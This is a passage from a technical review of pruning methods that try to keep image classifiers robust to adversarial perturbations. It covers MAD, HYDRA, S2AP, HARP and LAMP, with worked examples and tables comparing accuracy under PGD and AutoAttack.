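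The estimates can rank channels well on clean images. In the 2019 paper, Molchanov and colleagues compared the estimates with the measured effect of removing each channel from ResNets and DenseNets trained on ImageNet, and found a rank correlation above 93%.

### The procedure and its cost

Starting from an adversarially trained network, pruning with the adversarial score works as follows:

1. Attack a batch of images with PGD, using the network in its current state.
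2. Run the attacked images through the network, store each channel's outputs, and backpropagate the loss.
3. Multiply outputs by gradients, average over positions, take the absolute value for each image and add it to the channel's running total.
4. After enough batches, remove the channels with the lowest totals.
5. Fine-tune the remaining weights on attacked images, then return to step 1 until the network is small enough.

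Ten steps of PGD require ten forward and backward passes, and the score requires one more, so an adversarial score takes about eleven times as much computation as a clean one. Computing the scores on batches already used for adversarial fine-tuning adds almost no computation, because each update already runs the attack and the backward pass. Measuring the effect of removing each channel directly would take far more computation, because each of VGG16's 4,224 convolutional channels would need its own attack and evaluation.

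The procedure computes the attack before pruning, but the worst attack on the pruned network may be different. The resulting error is small when the network changes only slightly, but may not be after a large change. In their 2016 experiments, Molchanov and colleagues removed one channel at a time. The 2019 method removes about 2% of the original filters per round, after scoring them on 10 batches for CIFAR-10 or 30 for ImageNet.

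### Masking Adversarial Damage

*Optimal Brain Damage*, a pruning method that Yann LeCun, John Denker and Sara Solla published in 1990, ignores the first-order term because the average gradient is near zero after training. It uses the curvature of the loss instead, giving each weight w the score ½Hw², where H is the second derivative of the loss with respect to that weight.

*Masking Adversarial Damage* (Lee, Kim and Ro, 2022) argues that this shortcut fails on attacked images, because even an adversarially trained network misclassifies many of them. The paper's dense VGG16 had a robust accuracy of 45.9% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. A high loss alone doesn't prove the argument, since training can settle at a point where the loss is high but the average gradient is zero. But the gradient for a single misclassified image is usually well away from zero, because some small change to the weights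 would reduce the error. The paper's method, Masking Adversarial Damage (MAD), works on single images, so the objection holds in that setting.

MAD gets around the problem by finding other weights at which the first-order term is small. It attacks an image x, giving x′, and then trains a mask for that image while leaving the weights θ alone:

$$m^* = \arg\min_{m \in [0,1]^p} L(\theta \odot m,\, x',\, y)$$

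This mask can take any value between 0 and 1, so unlike an ordinary pruning mask, it can shrink a weight without removing it. Lee and colleagues ran 20 optimisation steps per mask. They applied the method only to adversarially trained networks, because the mask could not correct the mistakes well in ordinary ones.

The masked weights θ ⊙ m* are close to a minimum of the loss for that image. Going back from there to the original weights means a change of d = θ ⊙ (1 − m*), and with the first-order term gone, the loss rises by

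$$\Delta L_{\text{MAD}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\, d^\top H\, d$$

H is now the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to every pair of weights. The first-order term may not vanish entirely, because a mask entry that reaches 0 can still have a gradient pushing it lower. The formula leaves this out.

In another invented example, two weights each equal 0.5, have a second derivative of 2, and do not interact. The first has a mask entry of 0.2, so d = 0.4 and its saliency is 0.16. The second has a mask entry of 0.9, so d = 0.05 and its saliency is 0.0025. MAD therefore removes the second weight first.

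MAD keeps the first weight, even though the mask shrank it to lower the adversarial loss, and removes the weight that the mask hardly changed. The score measures how much a weight matters, regardless of whether its current value helps or harms. Lee and colleagues reason that predictions on attacked images are sensitive to a weight with high saliency, so adversarial training can use that weight to make the network robust.

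A mask trained on one attacked image fits that image too closely to be useful for others, so MAD averages the saliencies over the whole dataset. With a ten-step attack, this takes about 30 forward and backward passes per image, roughly as many as three epochs of adversarial training. It may be slower than this count suggests, since images with different masks cannot share a batch in the usual way.

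### Approximating the Hessian

The full Hessian is too large to compute. For the earlier example layer with 64 input and 64 output channels, its 36,864 weights alone would need 1.36 billion entries. MAD first replaces the Hessian with the Fisher information matrix, which is the average product of each pair of gradients. It then applies Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC), which splits the layer's matrix into two much smaller ones:

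$$H \approx Z \otimes A$$

The matrix A records how the layer's inputs vary together, and Z does the same for the gradients at its outputs. The symbol ⊗ means that every entry of Z multiplies a full copy of A. In the example layer, each filter has 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 weights, so A is 576 × 576. Z is 64 × 64.

MAD goes one step further and sets everything off the diagonal of Z to zero. This leaves 64 separate blocks, one for each filter. The method therefore accounts for interactions between weights in the same filter and ignores those between different filters. The j-th weight of filter i receives the share

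$$s_{ij} = \tfrac{1}{2}\, Z_{ii}\, d_{ij}\,(A\,d_i)_j$$

where d_i holds the changes for that filter. Optimal Brain Damage would use only the weight's own change, while here the product A d_i brings in the changes to its neighbours. The shares within a filter add up to a total that cannot be negative, although a single share can be.

After averaging, MAD ranks all the weights in the network together, removes the lowest-ranked ones in one step, and trains the rest adversarially for 60 epochs.

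### What the saliency scores found

In VGG16 networks for CIFAR-10, SVHN and Tiny-ImageNet, the most salient weights were mostly in the earliest layers. Lee and colleagues conclude that these layers, which detect features such as edges and colours, are the most sensitive to attack. Pruning by a ranking across the whole network therefore leaves these layers mostly intact.

Some of this peak probably comes from the network's architecture rather than from attacks. In a VGG16 for 32×32 images, the network applies each first-layer weight at 1,024 positions and each weight in the last convolutional layers at only 4. The first layer also has 1,728 weights, compared with 2.4 million in a late one, so each early weight has more influence on the output for clean images too.

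To test the ranking itself, Lee and colleagues removed weights from a VGG16 in three different orders. The results are for CIFAR-10.

| Sparsity | Weights removed | Clean accuracy | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | Least salient | 81.4% | 51.8% | 45.1% |
| 90% | Random | 70.5% | 43.5% | 39.7% |
| 90% | Most salient | 69.6% | 43.1% | 38.7% |
| 99% | Least salient | 61.5% | 41.0% | 35.0% |
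| 99% | Random | 46.3% | 31.3% | 28.4% |
| 99% | Most salient | 53.2% | 33.9% | 30.1% |

At 90% sparsity, removing the least salient weights gave 5.4 points higher accuracy under AutoAttack than removing weights at random. Removing the most salient weights was only one point worse than random removal, and at 99% sparsity it was 1.7 points better. If robustness depended on the highest-ranked weights, removing them should have been much worse than random removal. The scores therefore seem good at finding weights the network can spare but poor at ranking the rest.

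The test also doesn't show why the scores work, because they determine both how many weights each layer keeps and which ones. Keeping the same number per layer but choosing the weights at random would separate these two effects.

Random removal is also a weak baseline. At 90% sparsity, magnitude pruning of the same VGG16 reached 42.4% under AutoAttack, ADMM reached 42.9%, and a method that learns its scores by training a mask reached 43.5%. MAD beat magnitude pruning by only 0.4 points on ResNet18 (48.2% against 47.8%), though by 3.3 points on a wide ResNet. The pruned VGG16 was 1.6 points more robust than the dense one under PGD but 0.8 points less robust under AutoAttack, so the apparent gain from pruning came from testing with the weaker attack. Piras and colleagues could not reproduce MAD's CIFAR-10 results.

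### Is the second-order term worth computing?

Feng and colleagues combined their condition-number penalty with the first-order score. They attack the training images, multiply each weight by its adversarial gradient, and remove the weights whose products are closest to zero. They drop the second-order term on the grounds that changes to the weights are small. But pruning changes a weight by its entire value, so the change is small only for weights that were already small.

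Without the penalty, their first-order score can be roughly compared with MAD. On a wide ResNet for CIFAR-10, it reached 49.9% accuracy under AutoAttack at 90% sparsity, against 49.5% for MAD, and 45.6% at 95% sparsity, against 47.6%. This fits the idea that curvature matters more at higher sparsity, but the methods differ in other ways. The gaps are also small compared with the effect of the penalty, which raised the first-order results to 54.1% at 90% sparsity and 53.5% at 95%. The penalty acts while the remaining weights are training, so most of the method's advantage did not come from its choice of weights.

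### Scores for whole filters

One early filter rule seems to remove the filters that a saliency score would keep. *Robustness-Aware Filter Pruning for Robust Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (Lim, Roh and colleagues, 2021) removes filters that respond to non-robust features, which are patterns that help to predict the class but that a small perturbation can alter. Lim's master's thesis on the method, *적대적 공격 대응 신경망을 위한 강인함 기반 필터 프루닝 방법* (2022), describes it the same way. Piras and colleagues classify its criterion as "highest gradient magnitude" and that of magnitude pruning as "lowest weight magnitude". Together, these descriptions imply that the method removes the filters with the largest gradients. In the worked example, a rule of this kind applied to attacked images would remove channel A, while the adversarial score removes B.

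A large gradient could be a reason to keep a filter or to remove it, because it shows that the loss responds strongly to the filter but not why. The filter may carry evidence that survives the attack, or the attack may work through it. The second explanation is more plausible in a network that has had little training against attacks. Lim and colleagues trained on a "robust dataset", images that earlier researchers had altered to contain only robust features, so that training needed no attacks. Their pruned network reached 52.1% accuracy under attack, which they describe as 3.8% better than training on that dataset without pruning. They did not use AutoAttack. Lee and colleagues found that removing the most salient weights from an adversarially trained VGG16 did not help, but they removed individual weights instead of filters.

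In *Adversarial Network Pruning By Filter Robustness Estimation*, Zhuang, Ge and colleagues (2023) estimate each filter's contribution to the adversarial training loss and, as is usual, remove the filters that contribute least. With 90% of a VGG16 pruned on CIFAR-10, they report robust accuracy 12 to 37 points higher than that of earlier methods. Dense VGG16 networks score only about 50% under PGD, so a rival 37 points behind was probably close to chance level. The large lead may therefore reflect how badly some rivals fail at this pruning rate. The attack was also weak, since Piras and colleagues list the evaluation as PGD with fewer than ten steps and no AutoAttack.

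Other rules use signs of robustness instead of the gradient of the loss. Qian, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Robust filter pruning guided by deep frequency-features for edge intelligence*, observed that the feature maps of robust networks emphasise low frequencies (gradual changes across the image) when the input is an adversarial example. They score each filter by the ratio of low- to high-frequency content in its feature map and remove the filters with the lowest ratios, one layer at a time. They report a 14.1% improvement under AutoAttack for a VGG16 at a pruning rate of 90%.

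This is stronger evidence than a PGD result, but the ratio does not measure whether the network uses a filter. A filter that produces nearly the same smooth pattern for every image would score well but contribute almost nothing. Zhong and colleagues' smoothness rule also failed when used alone.

A rule that needs less computation uses batch normalisation, which rescales each channel by subtracting its mean, dividing by its standard deviation σ and multiplying by a learned factor γ. Jung and Song (2025), in *Two is Better than One*, describe a score that treats γw/σ as the effective size of a weight w. For example, a weight of 0.1 with γ = 2 and σ = 0.5 has an effective size of 0.4, while a weight of 0.3 with γ = 0.5 and σ = 1 has an effective size of 0.15. The score would therefore remove the second weight, although plain magnitude pruning would remove the first.

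The correction needs no attack and no backward pass, but it reflects robustness only to the extent that adversarial training has encoded it in γ and the weights. The 2019 method of Molchanov and colleagues can use gradients in the same layers. It multiplies γ and the channel's learned offset each by its own gradient, adds the two products and squares the sum.

### Limits of the scores

An adversarial score depends on the attack used to compute it. In the worked example, if the attacked gradients were computed at a budget of 8/255 and both gradients change linearly with the budget, the two channels have equal scores at 3/255. Pruning by score then removes channel A below that budget and channel B above it. The choice of norm could reverse a ranking in the same way. Merkle and colleagues found that the best pruning method differed between attacks, and a gradient-based score bases the selection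 on only one attack.

Jung and Song compared importance scores on a very small digit classifier with layers of 4, 5, 6 and 3 nodes. The important nodes differed considerably depending on whether the network was trained on clean or attacked images. After adversarial training on both clean and attacked images, the scores were closer to those from clean training, and some nodes that had been important in both earlier cases no longer were. Different scoring rules also ranked the nodes of the same network differently. Results from such a small network are weak evidence about a ResNet, but they show that a node's importance can depend on the training images and the scoring rule. Jung and Song use the disagreement between rules by pruning one network with several of them and combining the resulting networks' predictions.

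The scores also measure importance in the network before pruning. Fine-tuning then changes the weights, and a channel that was unimportant may become useful once others are removed. Feng, Tao and Wang (2024), in *Is Oracle Pruning the True Oracle?*, trained 37,000 models on clean data and found that, in networks the size of ResNet56 or larger, the loss just after pruning hardly predicted performance after retraining. Pruning in small rounds and rescoring after each reduces the problem, but MAD and the method with the conditioning penalty choose all the weights to remove from a single set of scores.

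Finally, most rules add up the effects of separate removals as if they were independent. *OrthoReg* (2020) points to evidence against this assumption, since features within a layer are highly correlated. In the earlier formula log(1 + e⁻ᵃ), suppose a = 4 and two identical channels each contribute 2. Removing either channel raises the loss by 0.11, because the other still supports the correct class. Removing both raises it by 0.68, about six times as much. Because the channels have equal scores, a single pruning step is likely to remove both.

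The assumption does less harm when little is pruned. When Molchanov and colleagues pruned the first layer of a small network, trying every combination of filters was not significantly better than removing the best single filter at each step, as long as they removed only a few. MAD's Hessian captures part of the redundancy between similar channels, because the next-layer weights applied to two such channels can belong to the same filter. But it leaves out interactions between the two filters that produce those channels, and between weights in different layers.

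## Learned masks and the share cut from each layer

MAD and the first-order scores measure each weight's importance in a network that still has all its weights. Another approach scores the weights while running the network in its pruned form, so each score reflects which other weights are missing. Training then adjusts the mask much as it normally adjusts the weights. The method also needs a layer budget, the share of weights to cut from each layer, and this choice can affect robustness as much as the scores do.

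### How to train a mask

Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *HYDRA*, start from an adversarially trained network and freeze its weights. They give every weight a score, which is a real number that gradient descent can change. For 20 passes over the training data, HYDRA repeats three steps on each batch:

1. In each layer, keep the weights whose scores have the largest magnitudes and set the others to zero. At 90% sparsity, every layer keeps a tenth of its weights.
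2. Attack the images with PGD, using the pruned network.
3. Backpropagate the adversarial loss and update all the scores, including those of the removed weights.

The final scores determine the mask, and adversarial fine-tuning then adjusts the remaining weights.

The third step has a mathematical problem. Let sᵢ be the magnitude of a weight's score, mᵢ its mask entry and θ̂ᵢ = mᵢθᵢ the weight after masking. By the chain rule, the gradient for the score includes the factor ∂mᵢ/∂sᵢ. The mask entry is 0 below the cutoff and 1 above it, so this factor is zero everywhere except at the jump, and the scores would never change. The straight-through estimator replaces the factor with 1, as if the mask entry were equal to the score:

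$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_i} \approx \theta_i \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat\theta_i}$$

The right-hand side is the first-order score for a single weight, its value multiplied by its adversarial gradient. HYDRA keeps the sign of this product. When the product is negative, a larger mask entry would lower the adversarial loss, so the update raises the score.

For example, suppose a layer may keep one of two weights, 0.5 and 0.4, and each weight's score starts equal to the weight. The adversarial gradients are 0.1 for the first weight and −0.3 for the second, so the products of weight and gradient are 0.05 and −0.12. With a learning rate of 0.5, the scores move to 0.475 and 0.46. If the gradients stay the same, the next update moves them to 0.45 and 0.52, and the second weight replaces the first. The second weight was set to zero until then, but its score could still rise because the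 gradient measures how the adversarial loss would change if the weight returned.

The estimator is rough, because the gradient measures the effect of a tiny change in a mask entry, while the actual change is from 0 to 1 or back. But the next batch uses the new mask, so training can correct some mistakes. In the earlier example of two identical channels, the product for each is only about 0.04 in magnitude while both are present. If the mask removes both, the magnitude rises to 1, and training would quickly raise both scores again.

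### Starting scores and early results

HYDRA sets the starting scores in proportion to the pretrained weights:

$$s_i^{(0)} = \sqrt{\frac{6}{\text{fan-in}}} \cdot \frac{\theta_i}{\max_j |\theta_j|}$$

The maximum is over the layer, and fan-in is the number of weights in each filter. In the earlier example layer, fan-in is 576, so the scores start between −0.10 and 0.10. The initial scores rank weights by magnitude, so HYDRA starts with the same mask as magnitude pruning, and training can change it from there.

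The starting point was very important. The table shows the robust accuracy of VGG16 on CIFAR-10 under 50 steps of PGD with ten restarts. The dense network scored 51.9%.

| Method | 90% sparsity | 95% | 99% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| HYDRA, scores proportional to weights | 49.5% | 48.7% | 41.7% |
| HYDRA, best of four random starts | 45.2% | 42.5% | 36.8% |
| Magnitude pruning | 47.7% | 45.2% | 34.1% |
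| Compact network trained from scratch | 45.6% | 42.3% | 24.6% |

At 90% and 95% sparsity, masks trained from random scores did worse than plain magnitude pruning, so 20 passes were not enough to recover the information already in the sizes of the weights. At 99%, the masks trained from random scores did better than magnitude pruning. Sehwag and colleagues found that the gradients for the scores were much larger when the scores started in proportion to the weights, which made training faster.

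Starting from the same dense VGG16, HYDRA beat ADMM by only 0.7 points at 90% sparsity (45.1% against 44.4%) but by 3.8 points at 99% (37.9% against 34.1%). It needed 20 passes to choose the mask, while ADMM needed 100. The trained masks discarded some large weights and kept some small ones. When pruning removed half of the filters instead of single weights, VGG16 fell from about 51% to 38.0% with HYDRA and to 34.7% with magnitude pruning, so learning the scores helped but did not prevent a large loss.

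In another experiment, they trained a VGG16 on clean images only, which gave it 95.0% clean accuracy and no robustness. They then trained a mask on the adversarial loss to remove half of the weights, without fine-tuning the rest. The pruned network had 43.5% robust accuracy, even though its remaining weights kept their values from clean training. This doesn't show that pruning itself makes networks robust, because the search for the mask used attacked images throughout.

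### Making the mask less sensitive to its scores

A mask depends only on which scores are above the cutoff, so small changes in the scores can replace many weights at once. Suppose the 36,864 scores in the example layer are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the layer keeps the top tenth. If each score just above the cutoff falls by 0.01 and each score just below it rises by 0.01, the new mask replaces about 369 weights, a tenth of those the layer keeps.

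Piras, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *S2AP*, try to find scores for which such changes do little harm. S2AP can be added to any method that learns scores. It looks for

$$\min_s \; \max_{\|z_\ell\| \le \gamma \|s_\ell\|} \; L_{\text{adv}}\big(\theta \odot M(s+z)\big)$$

where M turns scores into a mask and z is a change to the scores, which S2AP limits separately in each layer ℓ. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, γ is 0.001, so the change can be at most a thousandth of the size of the layer's scores. Each update has four steps:

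1. Attack the images with PGD, using the current pruned network.
2. Move the scores a short way in the direction that raises the adversarial loss, and scale the change back in any layer where it exceeds the limit.
3. Compute the gradient at these worse scores and use it to update the scores.
4. Subtract the change made in the second step.

S2AP begins after five ordinary passes over the data and continues for the remaining 15. It is designed to find a flat minimum, a region where the loss stays low when the scores change slightly. Measurements of the loss curvature confirmed that the minima were flatter. The masks also generally changed less during training.

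The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. HARP learns layer budgets as well as scores. The dense network scored 49.36%.

| Sparsity | HYDRA | HYDRA with S2AP | HARP | HARP with S2AP |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 80% | 47.55% | 48.30% | 48.86% | 50.10% |
| 90% | 46.76% | 47.27% | 49.47% | 50.34% |
| 95% | 42.95% | 44.21% | 48.29% | 49.50% |
| 99% | 36.10% | 37.24% | 42.24% | 42.98% |

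All eight comparisons favour S2AP, but the gains are small. S2AP improved HYDRA's results by about as much as they varied between runs. HARP's results varied less, so S2AP's gains over HARP are more convincing.

However, these gains do not come from the mask alone. The S2AP versions also use a different kind of fine-tuning, which trains the network to tolerate small harmful changes to its remaining weights. Such training raised a dense ResNet18's score by more than four points in the GRAPE experiments. Piras, Zhao and colleagues also tested the masks before fine-tuning, and the effect was less consistent. With HARP at 90% sparsity, S2AP raised robust accuracy from 49.42% to 49.60%, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. It lowered robust accuracy by 0.6 points at 95% sparsity and raised it by 0.9 points at 99%.

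The largest improvement before fine-tuning was in VGG16 at 99% sparsity, where HARP's mask reached 24.2% and the S2AP version reached 36.4%. Fine-tuning raised these scores to 41.4% and 42.0%, reducing the difference from 12.2 points to 0.6.

The HARP baseline is also a problem at 99% sparsity. The original HARP paper reported 45.5% under AutoAttack for a ResNet18 with the same kind of adversarial training and nearly the same dense accuracy, about three points higher than the baseline in the table. That gap is much larger than the 0.74 points that S2AP added.

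Perturbing the scores during the mask search worked better than perturbing the weights. With HARP at 90% sparsity, perturbing the weights gave 47.8% before fine-tuning, worse than perturbing nothing. Results on SVHN were erratic. For a wide ResNet pruned with HYDRA, S2AP gained 11 points at 99% sparsity but lost five at 95%.

S2AP's gains were smaller but more consistent on a vision transformer. Piras, Zhao and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on CIFAR-10 and used HYDRA to prune all its linear layers except the last. S2AP raised its robust accuracy from 26.5% to 27.9% at 20% sparsity and from 25.3% to 26.3% at 40%. They did not use HARP, because its method for learning layer budgets does not transfer directly to transformers. The transformer had only about 64% clean accuracy, so it is hard to predict from this test how pruning would affect a stronger one.

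S2AP raised the robust accuracy of a ResNet50 pruned with HARP on ImageNet from 24.1% to 25.6% at 90% sparsity and from 12.9% to 15.8% at 99%. The dense network scored 36.8% in the same experiments, so the loss from pruning was several times as large as the gain from S2AP.

The extra computation is modest because a ten-step attack already takes most of the time. Twenty passes of mask training for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 took 3.96 hours on one graphics card instead of 3.27. Five passes for ResNet50 on ImageNet took 17.1 hours instead of 15.1.

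*Towards Compact and Robust DNNs via Compression-aware Sharpness Minimization* (He and Chen, 2026) introduces C-SAM, which also aims for flat minima but targets a different kind of robustness. C-SAM trains a soft mask, whose entries can take any value between 0 and 1. Instead of searching for the most harmful change to the mask, it adds random noise to create two versions and penalises any difference between their predictions. Other penalties keep predictions stable when the image changes, and keep the soft mask's predictions close to those of the final mask of zeros and ones.

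C-SAM was tested on natural image changes, such as a face starting to smile, and has not been shown to resist deliberate attacks. A network passes the test on an image if its prediction has at least a 99.9% chance of staying correct across such changes. After C-SAM removed half of its weights, a ResNet18 for photographs of faces passed on 74 of the 100 test images, compared with 54 after magnitude pruning and 66 without pruning. Without C-SAM's penalty on differences between noisy masks, it passed on 68, only six fewer.

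The same experiments show why starting scores do not carry over from one method to another. Setting the mask in proportion to the weights, as HYDRA does, reduced C-SAM's accuracy to 0.5%. HYDRA only ranks its scores, whereas C-SAM multiplies the weights by them, so starting this way would shrink most weights to nearly zero. He and Chen avoided the problem by setting the mask entries for the largest weights to 1 and scaling the others from there.

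### Learning how much to cut from each layer

HYDRA removes the same share of weights from every layer, which can leave small layers with very few. The first layer of VGG16 has 1,728 weights, so at 99.9% sparsity it would keep one or two, and at most two of its 64 filters could respond to the image. A late layer with 2.4 million weights would keep about 2,400, which is more than the first layer has before pruning.

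*Holistic Adversarially Robust Pruning* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2023) reports that Bayesian Connectivity Sampling kept only two weights in the first layer of VGG16 at 99.9% sparsity, and the network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was at chance level. Starting the same method with uneven layer budgets raised accuracy under ten-step PGD from 10.0% to 30.3%.

An earlier method, Heracles, uses reinforcement learning to find a pruning budget for each layer, and existing pruning methods can use these budgets in place of equal ones. Zhao, Königl and Wressnegger presented it in *Non-Uniform Adversarially Robust Pruning* (2022) and reported better clean and robust accuracy at high compression, especially when pruning channels. *Adaptive Pruning with Module Robustness Sensitivity* (2024) instead links the amount of pruning to how sensitive each module is.

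HARP, from the 2023 paper, learns the budgets by gradient descent along with the scores. Each layer has a trainable number r, which sets the share of weights it keeps:

$$a_\ell = a_{\min} + (1-a_{\min})\,\sigma(r_\ell)$$

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The minimum a_min is a tenth of the target share for the whole network, so no layer can disappear. If the target is to keep 1% of all weights, every layer keeps at least 0.1%. HARP then minimises

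$$L_{\text{adv}} + \gamma \max\left\{\frac{\text{weights kept}}{\text{target number}} - 1,\; 0\right\}$$

If a network has 10 million weights and the target is to keep 1% of them, the target number is 100,000. HARP starts by keeping 10% of every layer, or a million weights, so the second term is initially 9γ. The term falls to zero when the network reaches its target, so there is no reward for pruning further. The factor γ starts small and grows in steps, which gives the network time to adapt before the pressure to shrink becomes strong.

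HARP uses the straight-through estimator for the layer shares as well as the scores. The share of weights kept in a layer tends to rise if keeping more of them would lower the adversarial loss, while the size penalty pushes the shares down. In VGG16, HARP kept more of the early layers and the last layer, and cut the middle ones heavily. This agrees with MAD's finding that early layers are the most sensitive. Equal and uneven starting budgets led to robust accuracies within 0.3 points of each other.

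For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 at 99% sparsity, HARP reached 45.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 40.9% for HYDRA and 45.3% for the dense network. At 99.9% sparsity, HARP reached 34.3% and HYDRA 24.0%. The dense network's accuracy is lower here than in the S2AP table because these networks had a different kind of adversarial training.

To prune channels, HARP gives each input channel one score, initially proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the channel's weights. It also measures the network's size in arithmetic operations instead of weights. In a ResNet, HARP prunes a shortcut by the same share as the layer it connects to, because their outputs can be added only if they have the same number of channels.

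VGG16 applies its early weights at many more positions than its late ones, so its early layers contain few of the network's weights but account for many of its operations. The best share to cut from each layer under a limit on weights may therefore be a poor choice under a limit on operations.

In Zhao and Wressnegger's channel experiments, HARP and ADMM performed similarly down to a quarter of the original computation, and HARP did better at a tenth and a twentieth. HYDRA already lost a lot of accuracy when computation was halved. The S2AP experiments partly contradict this, since a ResNet18 with a quarter of its computation scored 49.3% with HYDRA and 49.6% with HARP. A clear gap appeared only at a fifteenth of the original computation, where HYDRA scored 38.7% and HARP scored 48.3%. Both sets of results suggest that uneven layer budgets help most under heavy channel pruning, but they differ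 in how much pruning it takes for the advantage to appear.

### Separating the scores from the layer budgets

HARP's lead over HYDRA could come from better scores or from uneven budgets. A simple way to check is to combine an ordinary selection rule with a cheap rule for the budgets. Layer-Adaptive Magnitude Pruning (LAMP) is one such rule. It gives each weight the score

$$\frac{w_i^2}{\sum_{j:\,|w_j| \ge |w_i|} w_j^2}$$

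where the sum covers the weights in the same layer that are at least as large. It then ranks the scores across the whole network. Suppose one layer has weights 0.4 and 0.3, another has 0.2 and 0.1, and the network may keep two. Ranking by magnitude would remove the whole second layer. Under LAMP, the largest weight in each layer scores 1, while 0.3 scores 0.36 and 0.1 scores 0.2, so each layer keeps its larger weight. Within a layer, LAMP keeps the same order as magnitude pruning, so it affects only how many weights each layer keeps. It uses no attacked images and needs no training.

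Piras and colleagues ran this control on CIFAR-10 and measured accuracy under AutoAttack:

| Network | Sparsity | Magnitude pruning, equal shares | Magnitude pruning, LAMP shares |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet18 | 90% | 39.69% | 42.19% |
| ResNet18 | 95% | 37.57% | 39.94% |
| ResNet18 | 99% | 30.04% | 36.98% |
| VGG16 | 90% | 35.54% | 40.12% |
| VGG16 | 95% | 32.47% | 37.81% |
| VGG16 | 99% | 27.52% | 33.07% |

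LAMP added between 2.4 and 6.9 points with almost no extra computation. In the same study, HYDRA scored 43.34% on ResNet18 at 90% sparsity and 38.80% at 99%. It therefore beat magnitude pruning by 3.7 and 8.8 points when magnitude pruning cut an equal share from each layer, but by only 1.2 and 1.8 points when magnitude pruning used LAMP. The comparison is approximate, because Piras and colleagues do not state which dense network they used for the control, and their methods start from dense networks that differ in robustness.

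HYDRA prunes the same share of each layer, so uneven cutting cannot explain its gain over ordinary magnitude pruning. The control shows that changing the layer budgets can produce most of the same improvement without changing the selection rule. Developers of a new scoring method should therefore show that it beats magnitude pruning with LAMP before they attribute any gain to the scores.

Zhao and Wressnegger tested more combinations, all on the same dense networks. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under ten-step PGD. The dense ResNet18 had 50.1% accuracy and the dense VGG16 had 47.6%. One version of HARP learns only the share cut from each layer. The weights' pruning scores keep their starting order, so this version is magnitude pruning with learned layer shares.

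| Method | Layer shares | ResNet18, 99% | ResNet18, 99.9% | VGG16, 99% | VGG16, 99.9% |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ADMM | Equal | 42.3% | 20.6% | 37.5% | 17.5% |
| ADMM | LAMP | 48.3% | 34.1% | 46.4% | 32.4% |
| HYDRA | Equal | 45.8% | 26.1% | 41.5% | 21.0% |
| HYDRA | LAMP | 50.1% | 35.9% | 48.0% | 36.0% |
| HARP, scores only | Equal | 43.7% | 35.9% | 39.8% | 34.0% |
| HARP, shares only | Learned | 46.6% | 27.5% | 46.7% | 28.0% |
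| HARP | Learned | 50.4% | 39.4% | 48.7% | 37.4% |

At 99% sparsity, most of HARP's advantage over HYDRA comes from cutting a different share from each layer. HARP led HYDRA by 4.5 points on ResNet18 and 7.2 on VGG16, and using LAMP's layer shares in HYDRA closed about nine tenths of each gap. HYDRA's lead over ADMM also shrank by roughly half when both used LAMP's shares. Learning the scores still added 3.7 points on ResNet18 and 2.0 on VGG16 when the layer shares were already learned.

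The results at 99.9% sparsity are harder to interpret. HYDRA and the scores-only version of HARP both learn scores and cut the same share from each layer, but HARP's version scored 10 to 13 points higher, so some other difference in training must matter a great deal at this level. Uneven cutting added only about three points over the scores-only version, so comparing full HARP with HYDRA alone would overstate its effect.

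Ten-step PGD can also exaggerate differences between methods. For a ResNet18 on SVHN at 99% sparsity, HARP scored 57.2% and HYDRA 50.6% under this attack, but they scored 42.1% and 42.4% under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, HARP still led HYDRA under AutoAttack, but there are no AutoAttack results for the combinations with LAMP.

On ImageNet, HYDRA was less robust with LAMP's layer shares than with equal shares. With a ResNet50 at 90% sparsity, HYDRA's accuracy under AutoAttack was 19.8% with equal shares and 17.0% with LAMP, while HARP's was 22.6%. At 99% sparsity, the figures were 10.0%, 7.8% and 11.2%. LAMP tended to even out the number of weights left in each layer, while HARP kept more in the early layers and in the final layer, which separates 1,000 classes. Uneven cutting therefore helps only if the right layers keep the extra weights, and a rule that works well on CIFAR-10 may leave them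 in the wrong layers on a larger task.

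## Fine-tuning after pruning, with and without attacks

Nearly every method described so far ends by training the remaining weights on attacked images. A better mask and better fine-tuning both raise the final score, so comparing finished networks cannot separate their effects. Several researchers have instead kept the pruning rule fixed and varied the fine-tuning.

### Three ways to treat the same pruned network

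Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Compact and Robust Deep Neural Networks*, pruned a VGG16 and a wide ResNet that had been adversarially trained on CIFAR-10, removing either the smallest weights or the smallest filters. They compared pruning without fine-tuning to pruning in up to 40 rounds, with five epochs of fine-tuning after each round. The fine-tuning was either natural, using only clean images, or adversarial.

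Each cell in the table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under ten-step PGD at 8/255. The dense VGG16 scored 81.6% / 43.3% and the dense wide ResNet 85.1% / 42.6%.

| Network and what was removed | No fine-tuning | Natural fine-tuning | Adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| VGG16, 50% of weights | 78.1% / 40.0% | 84.9% / 31.8% | 80.9% / 41.4% |
| VGG16, 75% of weights | 63.2% / 28.4% | 85.9% / 32.9% | 80.2% / 40.8% |
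| VGG16, 90% of weights | 10.0% / 10.0% | 86.1% / 22.9% | 78.4% / 39.8% |
| VGG16, 50% by filters | 39.5% / 19.0% | 86.5% / 29.3% | 80.5% / 45.3% |
| VGG16, 75% by filters | 10.0% / 10.0% | 87.9% / 2.8% | 78.5% / 47.6% |
| VGG16, 90% by filters | 10.0% / 10.0% | 86.4% / 0.0% | 69.0% / 41.6% |
| Wide ResNet, 50% of weights | 80.9% / 33.4% | 86.6% / 36.4% | 85.0% / 41.1% |
| Wide ResNet, 75% of weights | 56.4% / 16.6% | 87.0% / 28.6% | 84.7% / 39.8% |
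| Wide ResNet, 90% of weights | 10.2% / 7.8% | 88.1% / 12.1% | 84.5% / 39.7% |
| Wide ResNet, 50% by filters | 14.7% / 10.0% | 89.8% / 4.2% | 82.3% / 44.5% |
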